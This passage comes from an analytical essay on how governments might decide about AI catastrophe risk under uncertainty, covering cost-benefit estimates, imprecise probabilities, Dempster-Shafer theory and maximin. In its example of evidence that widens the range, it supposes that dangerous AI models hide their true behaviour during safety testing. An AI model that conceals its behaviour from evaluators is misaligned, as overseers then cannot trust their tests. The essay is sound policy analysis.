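Lashkari's most important objection for policy is that a government may be unable to choose safety spending separately from the pace of AI development. Most proposals for reducing the risk would also affect how fast companies build the technology. If so, reducing the risk also means that people receive some of AI's benefits later or never, and Jones's model leaves out that loss. Lashkari also asks whether human extinction is the same loss as the deaths of all the individuals alive. The value of a statistical life measures what people would pay for their own safety, so it does not count the end of humanity as a separate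 loss.

### Prevention that passes an ordinary cost-benefit test

Much cheaper policies can pass the test without relying on Jones's model. In *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?*, Shulman and Thornley consider a ten-year US programme against nuclear war, engineered pandemics and AI disasters, which they project would cost less than $400 billion. It would include vaccines, protective equipment, wastewater monitoring for new pathogens, and AI safety research.

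They define a global catastrophe as an event that kills at least 5 billion people, a much higher threshold than the Forecasting Research Institute's. They use the philosopher Toby Ord's estimates to put the chance of one from these three sources at 17% over a century, or about 1.85% over a decade. They assume the programme would reduce the ten-year chance by 0.1 percentage points.

An American's chance of dying in such a catastrophe would be at least five in nine, because the world has fewer than 9 billion people. The programme would therefore save about 181,500 American lives in expectation. Shulman and Thornley value each life at $7 million, the bottom of the US Department of Transportation's range, which gives a total of $1.27 trillion. They then discount this at 7% a year for ten years, as though every benefit came at the end, and still get $646 billion. About 80% of the life-years saved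 would belong to Americans already alive.

The calculation gives no weight to people who would never be born. Shulman and Thornley consider this an advantage in a democracy. If the loss of future generations counted as overwhelmingly bad, a government would have to impose extreme sacrifices on living people for tiny reductions in risk, and voters wouldn't accept that.

The argument's weak point is its estimate that the programme would reduce the risk of catastrophe by 0.1 percentage points. Shulman and Thornley defend this figure by asking readers to imagine all the worlds that fit the present evidence and agree that the programme would prevent a catastrophe in at least one in a thousand of them. They call this a low bar and think 0.5 points is more likely. The programme would break even at about 0.06 points, so the argument still holds if 0.1 is somewhat too high, but not if it is much too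 high.

Most of the money would go to preventing pandemics, and there is an argument for that spending that doesn't depend on estimates of extinction risk. Shulman and Thornley cite an estimate that Covid-19 cost the United States $16 trillion. If a pandemic that bad comes about once a century, a measure that prevented one in five of them would be worth up to $32 billion a year.

AI safety and governance account for at most $10 billion of the cost. By the same arithmetic, that spending is worth its cost if it lowers the ten-year chance of a catastrophe that kills 5 billion people by about 0.0015 percentage points, or one in 65,000. It would have to eliminate about 1/700 of the AI risk on Ord's estimate, or about a tenth on the sceptics' figure of 0.12% by 2100, spread evenly over the decades. Both estimates are for existential catastrophe, which isn't quite the same event, but they suggest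 that a modest research budget could be worthwhile across most of the range. They don't support a ban or a programme that costs a hundred times as much.

### The same method can favour taking the risk

Jones, like Shulman and Thornley, considers what AI might destroy. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Nick Bostrom (2026), a philosopher who did much to make extinction risk an academic subject, also considers the lives it might save. He compares building superintelligence, an AI far more capable than people, to risky surgery on a patient who will otherwise die. About 170,000 people die every day, mostly of disease and ageing, and a superintelligence that did what people wanted might cure both.

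His simplest model compares launching a superintelligence now with never launching one. He assumes that without superintelligence, the average living person has 40 more years to live. If superintelligence ended ageing, people's yearly death rate would stay at that of a healthy 20-year-old, and they could expect to live about 1,400 more years. If the launch kills everyone with probability x, it raises life expectancy when (1 − x) × 1,400 is greater than 40, so when x is below about 97%.

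A government could also wait while researchers make the system safer. In Bostrom's next model, 2.5% of people die each year before the launch, and the risk of disaster falls by a constant percentage each year. Waiting is worthwhile as long as the yearly fall in that risk is greater than the share of people who die that year but would have survived a launch. His formula implies that the launch should come once the risk reaches

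(m₀ − m₁)/(m₀ + r)

where m₀ and m₁ are the yearly death rates before and after a successful launch, and r is the rate at which the risk declines. If the risk falls by 10% a year, this limit is about 19%. Starting from a 50% risk, people should wait a little over nine years, and starting from 20%, about eight months. If the risk falls by only 1% a year, the limit is 69%, and they should launch immediately at 50%, because waiting buys too little safety.

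In Bostrom's analysis, longer delays become worthwhile if we value distant years less, or if we assume that the thousandth year of life is worth less than the fortieth. Assuming that life would be much better after a successful launch favours shorter delays. He also expects safety research to speed up once developers have the actual system to study. In many cases, he therefore favours developing the system rapidly, then pausing for months or a few years before full use.

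Bostrom says the analysis doesn't by itself support any particular policy. He lists many ways a pause could backfire, such as moving development to less careful countries or becoming a permanent ban. He also leaves the interests of future generations for later work.

Much of the result depends on the assumption of 1,400 years. If a successful launch raised life expectancy from 40 years to only 60, the limit in the simple model would fall from 97% to 33%. In the timing model, with the risk starting at 20% and falling by 10% a year, the best delay would rise from eight months to almost eleven years. Medical progress without superintelligence has a similar effect. Bostrom accepts that waiting as long as 50 years might make sense if people became confident of an anti-ageing breakthrough, but he treats this as a variation and gives it no probability in the main comparison.

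Restricting the analysis to existing people matters even more. Suppose each person values humanity's future, beyond their own life, as much as F extra years of life, and suppose that humanity would survive without superintelligence. Launching immediately is then better than never launching only if x is below 1,360/(1,400 + F). This limit is 97% when F is zero, as before, but 12% when F is 10,000 and 1.3% when F is 100,000.

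In *Full speed ahead!*, Häggström objects strongly to this restriction. He has long admired Bostrom's work, and he finds it odd that a writer known for stressing the enormous number of future people leaves them all out. Bostrom's disclaimers don't satisfy him, because policymakers may take the conclusion and ignore the conditions. He also fears that AI executives will use the conclusion to justify racing ahead.

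His other objection is that the model counts years of good life when it should count what people want. If people were asked what chance of being killed by AI in 2030 they would accept in exchange for a thousand-year life, he expects most would reject the question as absurd. Many also care about what happens after they die. Bostrom's reply covers only concern for relatives who are alive now, which he thinks roughly cancels out because the young would wait less for their parents' sake and the old would wait longer for their grandchildren's.

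Häggström also points out that Bostrom never mentions consent. Häggström would require a solid majority of the world's population to agree before anyone launched a superintelligence. Bostrom himself gives a reason to take this seriously when he observes that people who are old, ill or poor have less to lose and should generally prefer an earlier launch than young and comfortable people. Averaging over the whole population would settle this conflict without the consent of either group.

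In a footnote, Bostrom allows the probability of doom to stand for the expected fraction of humanity that dies. Under that reading, a launch that was certain to kill 96% of people would be acceptable under the simple model if the rest lived for 1,400 years, because the average would be 56 years (4% of 1,400), compared with 40 without the launch. Giving less value to later years of life, using the standard adjustment that Bostrom takes from health economics, would lower the highest acceptable probability of doom in the simple model only from 97% to about 93%. People who find that launch monstrous are rejecting average life expectancy as the measure of success, so a better estimate of the probability wouldn't change their minds.

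### What waiting costs in the worked example

Bostrom's reasoning suggests a very different loss from Restrict than the 2 units assumed so far. Suppose, as before, that Restrict halves the risk, and let 1,000 units stand for the long lives that everyone now alive would lose in a catastrophe. If Restrict delays superintelligence by a year, about 2.5% of people die too early to benefit, a loss of about 25 units. A four-year delay means a loss of about 95 units.

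| What Restrict costs | Action threshold | Choice if p is 1.7% (geometric mean of odds) | Choice if p is 10% (arithmetic mean) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 units, as in the original example | 0.4% | Restrict | Restrict |
| 25 units, for a one-year delay | 5% | Proceed | Restrict |
| 95 units, for a four-year delay | 19% | Proceed | Proceed |

The forecasts are the same in every row. With a one-year delay, the choice depends as much on how much the delay reduces the risk as on how the government averages the forecasts. If the delay removed only a tenth of the risk, the threshold would be 25%, and the government should proceed whichever average it uses. If the delay halved the risk but the government valued future generations ten times as much as the people now alive, the threshold would be below 0.5%, and the government should restrict whichever average it uses.

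Evidence could narrow some of this disagreement, for example by showing how productive safety research is or whether medicine can extend life without superintelligence. For now, the effectiveness figures in all three analyses are assumptions, including Jones's 50%, Shulman and Thornley's 0.1 points and Bostrom's yearly rates of safety progress. Whether to count people who don't yet exist is an ethical question that the government can't settle with forecasts.

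## The view that one should reason with ranges instead of single numbers

Because people can reasonably disagree about how to average the sceptics' and the concerned group's estimates, some decision theorists think the government should keep the whole range of probabilities and choose with rules that don't need a single number.

### Why someone might refuse to name one probability

The economist Daniel Ellsberg described the best-known case in 1961. An urn contains 30 red balls and 60 others that are black or yellow in unknown proportions. A player can win $100 by betting that a ball drawn from the urn will be red or by betting that it will be black, and many people choose red. The player then chooses between betting on red or yellow and betting on black or yellow. Many of the people who chose red now choose black or yellow.

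No single probability for black explains both choices. Red is the better bet only for someone who thinks black is less likely than red. In the second choice yellow wins either way, so "black or yellow" is better only for someone who thinks black is more likely than red. These players seem to be choosing the bets whose odds they know (1 in 3 and 2 in 3). Economists call this ambiguity aversion, and they disagree about whether it is rational. Nehring (2009), in *Coping Rationally with Ambiguity*, agrees with critics that the existing theories fail to justify Ellsberg's choices. He thinks people who don't know the odds should look for robust choices instead of just avoiding unknown odds.

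Another argument for ranges is based on evidence instead of preferences. Elga (2010) explains it well in *Subjective Probabilities should be Sharp*, although he rejects its conclusion. A stranger in the street pulls a tube of toothpaste out of a bag, then a live jellyfish, then a travel-sized tube of toothpaste. Any exact probability that the next object will be toothpaste seems arbitrary, and more computing power wouldn't help, because the evidence is too limited to support an exact number.

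The philosopher Isaac Levi and the statistician Peter Walley therefore represent a person's beliefs by a set of probability functions. Each function assigns a single probability to every event, as an ordinary Bayesian does. For Ellsberg's urn, the set could contain one function for each possible number of black balls, from 0 to 60. The chances of black and yellow then each range from 0 to 2/3, but they add up to 2/3 in every function, which two separate ranges would not show. When new evidence arrives, the person updates each function by the usual Bayesian rule.

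The idea predates Ellsberg's urn. John Maynard Keynes argued in 1921 that some probabilities have no numerical value, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supplement to Imprecise Probabilities*. Researchers now use models of imprecise probability in statistics, psychology and behavioural economics.

Someone who reasons with a set declines to give the possibilities in it the weights that a government would need to average them into one number. The essay *Should you go with your best guess?* describes this as suspending judgement, and distinguishes it from merely distrusting exact numbers or allowing for errors in a model.

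### Belief, Plausibility and ignorance

A related method, based on Dempster-Shafer theory, starts from the strength of the evidence. Arthur Dempster and Glenn Shafer developed the theory in the 1960s and 1970s. Lohn (2026) recommends the method for AI in *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk*, a brief for the Center for Security and Emerging Technology at Georgetown University.

Lohn imagines a six-sided die of which someone has seen only three sides, one with a star and two blank. At least one of the six sides has a star, so the person's Belief in a star, in the technical sense, is 1/6. At most four sides could have stars, because two are blank, so the Plausibility of a star is 4/6. If she had to give a single probability, she might say 1/3, because a third of the sides she has seen have stars. The gap between 1/6 and 4/6 is due to the three unseen sides.

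He writes this as a triplet of certainty for the event, certainty against it, and ignorance. The die's triplet is [1/6, 2/6, 3/6]. Belief is the first number, and Plausibility is the first plus the third. Certainty for an event doesn't determine certainty against it. If a witness who is 80% reliable accuses a suspect, a juror has a Belief of 80% in the suspect's guilt but no evidence of innocence, because an unreliable witness can still be right.

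Experts on AI usually give only a probability, and many different triplets could give the same probability. Lohn's example uses probabilities of 0.1% for the sceptical group and 25% for the concerned group in the adversarial collaboration, which differ slightly from the figures in the Proceed/Restrict example. The sceptics' triplet could be [0.0005, 0.4995, 0.5] and the concerned group's [0.0005, 0.0015, 0.998]. Both groups would then have the same Belief in a catastrophe, 0.05%, and would disagree only about the evidence against it and how much they don't know.

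Lohn offers this as a mathematical possibility, but he thinks the groups' Beliefs probably did differ, because they made different arguments. The concerned group pointed to intelligent species that had driven less intelligent ones extinct, while the sceptics thought sweeping changes usually come slowly.

The example also relies on a questionable formula. Lohn calculates a probability by dividing certainty for the event by the sum of certainty for and certainty against, leaving out ignorance. This works for the die if the unseen sides are likely to resemble the others. But the formula also gives 25% for the triplet [0.001, 0.003, 0.996], although the person knows almost nothing. Splitting the ignorance evenly between the two outcomes would give 49.9%.

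Lohn then combines the estimates of two imaginary experts, who are 15% and 20% certain of a catastrophe. If each assigns the rest of their certainty to safety, their triplets are [0.15, 0.85, 0] and [0.2, 0.8, 0]. Multiplying the matching numbers gives 0.03 for agreement on catastrophe and 0.68 for agreement on safety. The remaining 0.29 is conflict, which comes from the products that pair one expert's certainty of catastrophe with the other's certainty of safety.

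Yager's rule counts the conflict as ignorance, so the combined triplet is [0.03, 0.68, 0.29]. Dempster's rule discards the conflict and divides the other numbers by 0.71 so that they add up to 1, which gives [0.042, 0.958, 0].

| What the experts mean by 15% and 20% | Rule | Belief in catastrophe | Plausibility of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| The remainder is certainty of safety | Dempster | 4.2% | 4.2% |
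| The remainder is certainty of safety | Yager | 3% | 32% |
| The remainder is ignorance | Either | 32% | 100% |
| The remainder is certainty of safety, but each expert is only 30% reliable | Dempster | 7.8% | 58% |
| The same, with 30% reliability | Yager | 7.6% | 59% |

The same two statements can therefore lead to a Belief of 3% or 32%. In the first row, the result is lower than either expert's figure because Dempster's rule treats the two figures as independent evidence that a catastrophe is less likely than not. AI experts often read the same papers, so they are rarely independent. For experts who interpret the same evidence differently, Lohn suggests logarithmic pooling, a kind of geometric average. With the less reliable experts, it gives a Belief of 5.2%, between their figures of 4.5% and 6%.

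Lohn concedes that having several methods with "strange and varied outcomes" is an important shortcoming, and that none of them is always best. The computer scientist Lotfi Zadeh gave a famous example of a strange outcome from Dempster's rule. One doctor is 99% certain that a patient has meningitis, another is 99% certain of concussion, and each gives a 1% chance of a brain tumour. Dempster's rule discards everything they disagree on, so the combined result is that the patient certainly has a tumour.

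He also accepts that asking for Belief and Plausibility is still an attempt "to quantify the unknowable", and that policymakers should be as sceptical of these answers as they are of probabilities. Experts might even be less accurate when giving them, because they have more practice with probabilities. His main aim is clearer communication, and asking separately about evidence for and against a catastrophe could well achieve that, even if nobody combines the answers with a formula.

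But if a government treats Belief and Plausibility as the ends of a range, the sceptics' triplet above gives 0.05% to about 50%, and the concerned group's gives 0.05% to almost 100%. Both ranges contain the action threshold of 0.4%, so the government can't tell from them whether to act.

### Rules for choosing with a range

*Decision Making under Uncertainty using Imprecise Probabilities* (Troffaes, 2018) compares several rules for this situation and shows that they can recommend different acts. In the worked example, the expected loss from the bottom of the range to the top runs from 1.2 to 200 units for Proceed and from 2.6 to 102 units for Restrict.

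Gamma-maximin, where "Gamma" refers to the set of probabilities, picks the act whose worst expected loss is smallest. It selects Restrict, whose worst expected loss is 102, over Proceed, whose worst is 200. The sceptics' estimate has no influence, and the government acts as if the concerned group were right. In *Maximal cluelessness*, the philosopher Andreas Mogensen (2019) objects that rationality may permit such pessimism but surely doesn't require it. The optimistic counterpart, Gamma-maximax, picks the act whose best expected loss is smallest. It selects Proceed, with 1.2, over Restrict, with 2.6.

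An act's regret at a given probability is how far it falls short of the best act at that probability. Minimax regret picks the act with the smaller maximum regret, which is Restrict, at 1.4 units against 98 for Proceed.

The Hurwicz rule takes a weighted average of an act's worst and best expected losses. With a weight of w on the worst, Proceed scores 200w + 1.2(1 − w) and Restrict scores 102w + 2.6(1 − w). Restrict has the lower score when w is above about 1.4%. The concerned group needed the same weight when the government took an arithmetic mean, because the calculation is the same. Here, though, w measures how cautious the government wants to be, whereas the earlier weight measured its confidence in the concerned group.

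E-admissibility, Levi's rule in its basic form, permits any act that has the lowest expected loss under at least one probability in the set. Proceed has the lowest expected loss at 0.12% and Restrict does at 20%, so the rule permits both. Maximality, which Walley favoured, rules out an act only if some other act has a lower expected loss under every probability in the set. It also permits both acts here.

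With only two acts, E-admissibility and maximality always agree. They can differ if the government also has a half-measure that costs 1.1 units and cuts the risk by a quarter. The half-measure has a lower expected loss than Restrict when p is below 0.36%, and a lower one than Proceed when p is above 0.44%, but it never has the lowest of the three, so maximality permits it but E-admissibility doesn't. A government that likes compromises may prefer maximality, although one of the other two acts has a lower expected loss than the half-measure whichever estimate is right.

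The next table also uses the higher costs from the discussion of delay, 25 units for one year and 95 for four.

| Rule | Restrict costs 2 units | Restrict costs 25 units | Restrict costs 95 units |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gamma-maximin | Restrict | Restrict | Restrict |
| Gamma-maximax | Proceed | Proceed | Proceed |
| Minimax regret | Restrict | Restrict | Proceed |
| Hurwicz | Restrict if w is above 1.4% | Restrict if w is above 25% | Restrict if w is above 95% |
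| E-admissibility and maximality | Either | Either | Either |

When the cost is 95 units, Gamma-maximin still selects Restrict because its worst expected loss is 195 units and Proceed's is 200. The government would accept a certain loss of 95 units for a net advantage of 5 units at the top of the range. If the concerned group had said 18% instead of 20%, the rule would have selected Proceed.

Minimax regret is less extreme. With two acts like these, it makes the same choice as someone who believes the midpoint of the range, about 10%. But its ranking of two acts can depend on a third act that nobody would choose. Suppose Restrict costs 48 units. The largest possible regret is then 47.4 units for Restrict and 52 for Proceed, so the rule selects Restrict. Now add Race, which gains 10 units but raises the risk of catastrophe by half. Race is the worst of the three by this rule, with a possible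 regret of 142. But because Race does well at 0.12%, adding it raises the largest regret for Restrict to 56.8, above Proceed's 52, and the rule switches to Proceed.

In this example, every rule that gives a definite answer treats some value within the range as if it were the probability, while the other rules leave the choice open. The government can defend using such a value as an attitude to risk, but it then has to explain why that attitude should count for more than its evidence.

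### Turning down a sure gain

Elga argues that people who reason with ranges can't choose sensibly. He describes two bets on a claim, such as that it will rain tomorrow. Bet A loses $10 if it rains and wins $15 if it doesn't. Bet B wins $15 if it rains and loses $10 if it doesn't. Anyone who accepts both is certain to gain $5.

A person knows that she will be offered Bet A and, immediately afterwards, Bet B. Her range for rain is 10% to 80%. Bet A is worth taking if the probability is below 60%, and Bet B if it is above 40%. Her range includes values on both sides of each figure, so maximality and E-admissibility permit her to refuse Bet A and then refuse Bet B. She would then get nothing, when she could have had a certain $5 by accepting both. Someone with a single probability would accept at least one bet, because every probability is below 60% or above 40%.

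Elga considers several ways to prevent this and rejects them all. The bettor could use the midpoint of her range, 45%, but then a ticket that pays $100 if it rains is worth exactly $45 to her, and she has lost her reason for refusing a single number. She could narrow her range after refusing Bet A, but refusing a bet gives her no evidence about the weather. She could plan to accept Bet B if she refuses Bet A. Elga replies that, once Bet A is gone, Bet B has the same possible results as if she had never been offered Bet A. If she cares only about money, her earlier refusal shouldn't affect her choice.

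Levi accepted that his theory could permit both refusals and saw no obligation to use the same probability in both decisions. Other philosophers have challenged Elga's standard of rationality. Bradley and Steele (2014), in *Should subjective probabilities be sharp?*, argue that his assumptions are too strong and that a person with a range can make reasonable sequences of choices. Chandler, in *Subjective Probabilities Need Not Be Sharp*, defends a slightly weaker principle, which at least one model with sets of probabilities satisfies.

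Mogensen reports another reply, in which the person uses Gamma-maximin and reasons backwards from the last choice. If she has refused Bet A, she will also refuse Bet B, because its worst expected result is a loss of $7.50. If she has accepted Bet A, she will accept Bet B, because the two together guarantee $5. She knows that accepting Bet A leads to $5 and refusing it leads to nothing, so she accepts it.

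Elga's argument is a serious problem for someone who makes each choice in isolation, but it's less serious for a government. A legislature can consider two measures together and pass them in one bill, and maximality would never permit it to reject both when accepting both is certain to be better. Companies and citizens also rely on a government's plans, which gives it a reason to keep to them that the person in the example lacks. Governments should therefore review related AI policies together, because two ministries that each use a range and never compare their decisions could easily reject both measures.

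### Evidence that widens the range

When someone reasons with a set of probabilities, new evidence can increase their uncertainty, whatever the evidence turns out to be. This is called dilation, and it is the opposite of what people normally expect evidence to do. Wheeler credits Teddy Seidenfeld and Larry Wasserman with important work on it in *A Gentle Approach to Imprecise Probability*.

Suppose the government puts the chance that a new AI model will cause a catastrophe at exactly 10%, and it can test the model for free. Half of all safe models behave perfectly in the test. A dangerous model might misbehave, or it might hide what it would do after release, so the government knows only that between 10% and 90% of dangerous models behave perfectly. Whether this model behaves perfectly or misbehaves, Bayes' rule gives a probability of catastrophe between 2.2% and 16.7%. The government therefore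 knows before the test that either result will replace its exact figure with a wide range.

A rule for ranges can then recommend refusing the test. Suppose Restrict costs 60 units, which makes the action threshold 12%. At a probability of exactly 10%, the expected loss is 100 units for Proceed and 110 for Restrict, so the government should proceed. But if it uses Gamma-maximin, it would restrict after the test whatever the result, because the worst expected loss would be 167 units for Proceed and 143 for Restrict. By its present estimate, restricting is 10 units worse than proceeding, so it should be willing to pay up to 10 units to avoid a free test. Mogensen cites a general proof by Bradley and Steele that Gamma-maximin can require people to pay to avoid free information. Maximality sometimes permits this but doesn't require it.

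A Bayesian avoids the problem by choosing one figure for how often dangerous models behave perfectly. If she chooses 50%, her estimate stays at 10% after the test. But she is then assuming that dangerous models pass exactly as often as safe ones, which nobody knows. Defenders of ranges can reply that the wider range accurately reflects the evidence, because the government has seen a result but cannot tell whether it is good news or bad. In his doctoral thesis, Seamus Bradley, who co-wrote the reply to Elga, defends sets of probabilities against the objection from dilation.

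That reply explains the wider range, but it doesn't justify paying to avoid the test. The government could instead commit itself to a decision before it sees the result, as it could with Elga's bets. It could also start by studying how often dangerous models hide their behaviour. If it learned that only 10% of dangerous models behave perfectly, a perfect result would lower the probability to 2.2% and a bad one would raise it to 16.7%. With a threshold of 12%, it would proceed after a perfect result and restrict after a bad one, so the test would be well worth running.

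### Rules that permit too much

Maximality has some advantages over its rivals, since it requires neither pessimism nor a preference that the evidence doesn't support. Mogensen thinks it is too plausible to rule out, but he shows that it may give little guidance.

His example is a choice between two charities. The Make-A-Wish Foundation spends about $7,500 on average to give a seriously ill child a special experience. The Against Malaria Foundation distributes bed nets and, according to a 2018 estimate by the charity evaluator GiveWell, saves a young child's life for about $4,500. The choice seems easy for someone who wants to do the most good.

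Mogensen argues that it is hard to tell whether a charity that saves children's lives does more good than Make-A-Wish, because most of the consequences come later. Saving children might increase the population, or reduce it if parents respond by having fewer children. A larger population might damage the environment or produce more inventions. Any of these changes could slightly alter the risk of human extinction, and if future generations count, a tiny change in that risk could outweigh everything else. Nobody has good evidence about the direction of the total effect. A reasonable set of probabilities would therefore include some under which Make-A-Wish does more good, and maximality would permit a donation to either charity.

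He expects the same problem with efforts to prevent extinction, including work on AI risk, because there is so little evidence that they succeed. In the worked example, the government assumes that Restrict halves the risk, but Narayanan and Kapoor think restrictions would probably increase it. If the set includes probabilities under which Restrict raises the risk by a tenth, maximality permits Proceed even when everyone agrees that p is 20%.

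Mogensen acknowledges that he can't prove that a reasonable person's probabilities must be spread so widely, and he relies on intuition for that step in the argument. He is also inclined to believe the usual recommendations of people who compare charities this way, but he doesn't know how to defend them without understating the uncertainty.

The forum post *A note against the maximality rule* applies a similar objection to an AI pause. Suppose the chance that a pause would reduce existential risk is between 45% and 65%. Maximality then permits supporting the pause, opposing it or doing nothing. The post objects that only the two ends of the range matter under this rule, even though most values in the range favour the pause. A person with such a range gets no more guidance than a Bayesian who thinks the odds are exactly even.

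The ends of a range are also its least reliable part. *Defusing cluelessness with degrees of justification* argues that no sharp line separates plausible probabilities from implausible ones, so a rule shouldn't depend on exactly where someone draws it. In the Proceed/Restrict example, raising the bottom of the range from 0.12% to 0.41% would change the verdict from "either" to "Restrict", but no available evidence could justify choosing one of those figures over the other.

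One reply is to give less weight to the probabilities that are hardest to justify. This is sensible, but if the weights are exact, the government is again calculating an average. It could use rough weights instead. These are enough when Restrict costs only 2 units, because the government can tell that the concerned group deserves a weight of more than 1.4% without knowing whether it deserves 10% or 60%. But if Restrict costs 25 units, the group needs a weight of about 25%, and many people couldn't say whether it deserves that much.

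Another reply is that maximality is only the first step. Levi's full theory adds conditions, based on the person's values, for choosing among the acts that the probabilities permit. A government could, for example, take the act with the better worst case, which here is Restrict. It could also place the burden of proof on those who want to limit freedom, as Narayanan and Kapoor do, and proceed. Maximality doesn't determine which of these principles to use, but it does show that the government's choice depends on one of them and not on the forecasts alone.

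A government can also reduce the problem by restricting which effects it counts. Mogensen's argument depends on giving great weight to the distant future. Under Shulman and Thornley's programme, a government counts only benefits to Americans over a short period, so the calculation leaves out a policy's effects on people born in a thousand years. The remaining uncertainty may still be large, but it has a limit.

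### Events that nobody has listed

Every rule so far requires a list of possible outcomes. Each unseen side of Lohn's die either has a star or doesn't, but an AI system might cause a kind of harm that nobody has thought of. *Dark Speculation* (Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues, 2025) argues that this makes AI harder to assess than new medicines. Doctors know what liver damage is, even if they don't know how often a new drug will cause it.

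The paper divides possible catastrophes into those people have observed, those they have only imagined, and those God alone knows. It warns against the "Lucretius problem", Nassim Taleb's name for the habit of assuming that nothing can be worse than the worst event on record. It proposes imagining disasters systematically, so that more of them move into the second group before they happen.

This is modelled on an exercise in which the US Terrorism Risk Insurance Program asked insurers to estimate their losses from an imaginary car bomb that spreads radioactive caesium over Atlanta. The scenario specified the street corner, the time of day and the wind direction. Nothing like it had happened, but insurers could compare it with the buildings and workers they covered.

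Carpenter and colleagues would have an agency write similarly detailed stories about AI. In one of their examples, a terrorist uses an AI system to design a nerve agent and releases it on New York subway trains carrying 5,000 people. Insurance experts would then estimate how likely each event is and how much damage it would do. The agency would combine their estimates with data on past events, publish the result and start on another story. Because the writers wouldn't estimate the probabilities themselves, they should be less likely to exaggerate the danger of their scenarios.

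In the paper's model, the yearly expected loss from a type of catastrophe is λ × ξ, where λ is its frequency and ξ is the average damage. An analyst who doesn't speculate still notices an imagined risk with probability π, so on average she underestimates the loss by (1 − π) × λ × ξ. Suppose an event that happens once in 200 years does damage worth 100 units. Its expected loss is 0.5 units a year, and an analyst with a 20% chance of noticing it would miss 0.4 of those units on average.

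This result depends on the assumption that errors in the experts' estimates cancel out on average. Carpenter and colleagues allow for random errors in the estimated damage, which make the total less precise, but vivid stories may make people overestimate a risk consistently. They recognise that a frightening enough estimate could lead a regulator to ban a technology unnecessarily, but they expect that working through the details of an implausible story will usually make people less worried. They support their proposal with a mathematical model, not a trial.

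The Atlanta exercise is also weaker evidence than it first appears. The insurers mainly estimated losses, which they could do from their own records. The exercise didn't show that they can estimate the probability of an event with no precedent, which is the harder task for AI. A very detailed scenario is also a problem, because the chance of a bomb on one particular corner at one particular time is practically zero. The experts need to estimate the probability of a whole class of similar attacks, and somebody has to decide how broad that class is.

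Detailed stories may be more useful for designing policies than for estimating probabilities. The paper's format includes earlier actions that would have prevented the disaster. In the subway story, the AI company could have made its system refuse the request, or the laboratory could have controlled access to its equipment. A government that has worked through many such stories can check whether Restrict would have stopped the disaster in most of them or only a few, which gives some evidence about whether the measure halves the risk.

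However many stories the agency writes, it will leave some possible events out. Carpenter and colleagues warn in a footnote that an analyst who has imagined many disasters may become overconfident and underestimate the ones she has missed. Someone who has never tried to imagine them might naively assume that the unknown part is very large, and could be closer to the truth than the analyst.

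## The view that one should guard against the worst case

If even a long list of imagined disasters is incomplete, a government may distrust every probability it has, including the ends of its range. Maximin is a rule that needs no probabilities. The government finds the worst outcome of each act and chooses the act whose worst outcome is least bad. (Gamma-maximin compares expected losses, so it still needs a range.)

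In the worked example, maximin selects Proceed, despite the rule's reputation for extreme caution. The worst outcome of Proceed is a catastrophe, a loss of 1,000 units. Restrict makes a catastrophe half as likely but doesn't rule it out, so its worst outcome is a catastrophe plus the 2 units lost through the restriction itself, a total loss of 1,002 units. Maximin compares only the worst outcomes and ignores their probabilities, so the lower chance of a catastrophe under Restrict doesn't affect the choice.

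The rule favours caution only when some act removes the worst outcome entirely. Suppose the government could also choose Ban, which costs 45 units and eliminates the risk. Maximin selects Ban, and would even if Ban cost 999 units. If the sceptics are right that p is 0.12%, the government would give up 45 units to prevent an expected loss of 1.2.

### When its defenders would use it

Results like these are why few defenders of maximin would use it everywhere. The political philosopher John Rawls used it in 1971 to argue about justice, imagining people who must choose the principles of their society without knowing what place they will have in it. He called maximin a rule of thumb for special circumstances. Sunstein (2024), in *Knightian uncertainty in the regulatory context*, lists the three features Rawls had in mind:

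- People have no reliable probabilities.
- They care very little about what they could gain beyond the minimum that the cautious choice guarantees.
- The other choices could lead to outcomes they could hardly accept.

Rawls thought the case for maximin was strongest when all three were present to a high degree.

In 2006 the philosopher Stephen Gardiner turned these conditions into a precautionary principle for environmental policy. In one of his examples, a person chooses between an option that leads either to a gain of $100 or to being shot, and an option that leads either to a gain of $50 or to a slap on the wrist. Someone who has no idea how likely each result is should take the second option, because the extra $50 isn't worth the danger. Gardiner also requires the threat to be realistic, so that a government doesn't have to guard against every disaster somebody can describe.

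Gardiner thought climate change met the conditions, partly because the world economy could manage the cost of stabilising emissions. Sunstein, a Harvard law professor, disagrees about the cost and expects that a strict use of maximin would sharply raise energy prices and cause unemployment and poverty. Gardiner also applied his principle to genetically modified crops, and the philosopher Jon Elster applied maximin to nuclear power. Sunstein observes that both examples now look less convincing.

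Sunstein has proposed his own precautionary principle for catastrophic harm. Farber (2022), in *Catastrophic uncertainty and regulatory impact analysis*, describes several versions of it. The mildest requires only that regulators consider even very unlikely catastrophes. A stronger version adds a margin of safety, much as a household buys insurance, with a smaller margin if safety is expensive. The strongest requires regulators to identify the worst case and try to eliminate it.

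How far regulators should go to guard against the worst case depends partly on how little they know. Sunstein calls their uncertainty "bounded" if they have a probability range, and unbounded, or "pure", if they can't put any limits on the probability.

Bounded uncertainty sometimes doesn't affect the decision. If a cybersecurity rule costs $100 million and its benefits are between $150 million and $5 billion, the government should adopt it, because even the lowest benefit exceeds the cost. Restrict is a harder case, because its benefit could be smaller or larger than its cost.

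Economists have long objected that only someone infinitely averse to risk would follow maximin. Suppose one option has a 99.9999% chance of great wealth and a 0.0001% chance of a terrible outcome. Another has a 60% chance of a very bad outcome and a 40% chance of one just short of terrible. Maximin selects the second because its worst outcome is slightly less bad. Sunstein replies that the example includes probabilities, so it is irrelevant to cases where none are available. He accepts that the objection can work under bounded uncertainty if the probability of the worst outcome is small throughout the possible range.

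Sunstein also rejects the economist Milton Friedman's claim, which follows Savage, that we can treat people as if they gave every event a probability. An observer could work out probabilities from the choices Sunstein's two Labradors make about cars and strange noises, but that doesn't mean the dogs know the odds.

Sunstein advises governments to ask how much worse the worst case is than the other bad outcomes, and what they would lose by avoiding it. For example, a technology might bring $2 billion a year at best and lose $10 million a year at worst. Maximin requires a ban, but a country that can easily afford to lose $10 million should allow the technology. In an earlier article, *Maximin*, he argued that the rule usually makes people worse off but is attractive under certain conditions, such as when the worst cases are very bad and not improbable. Ordinary cost-benefit analysis may then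 recommend the same thing.

### Whether AI meets the conditions

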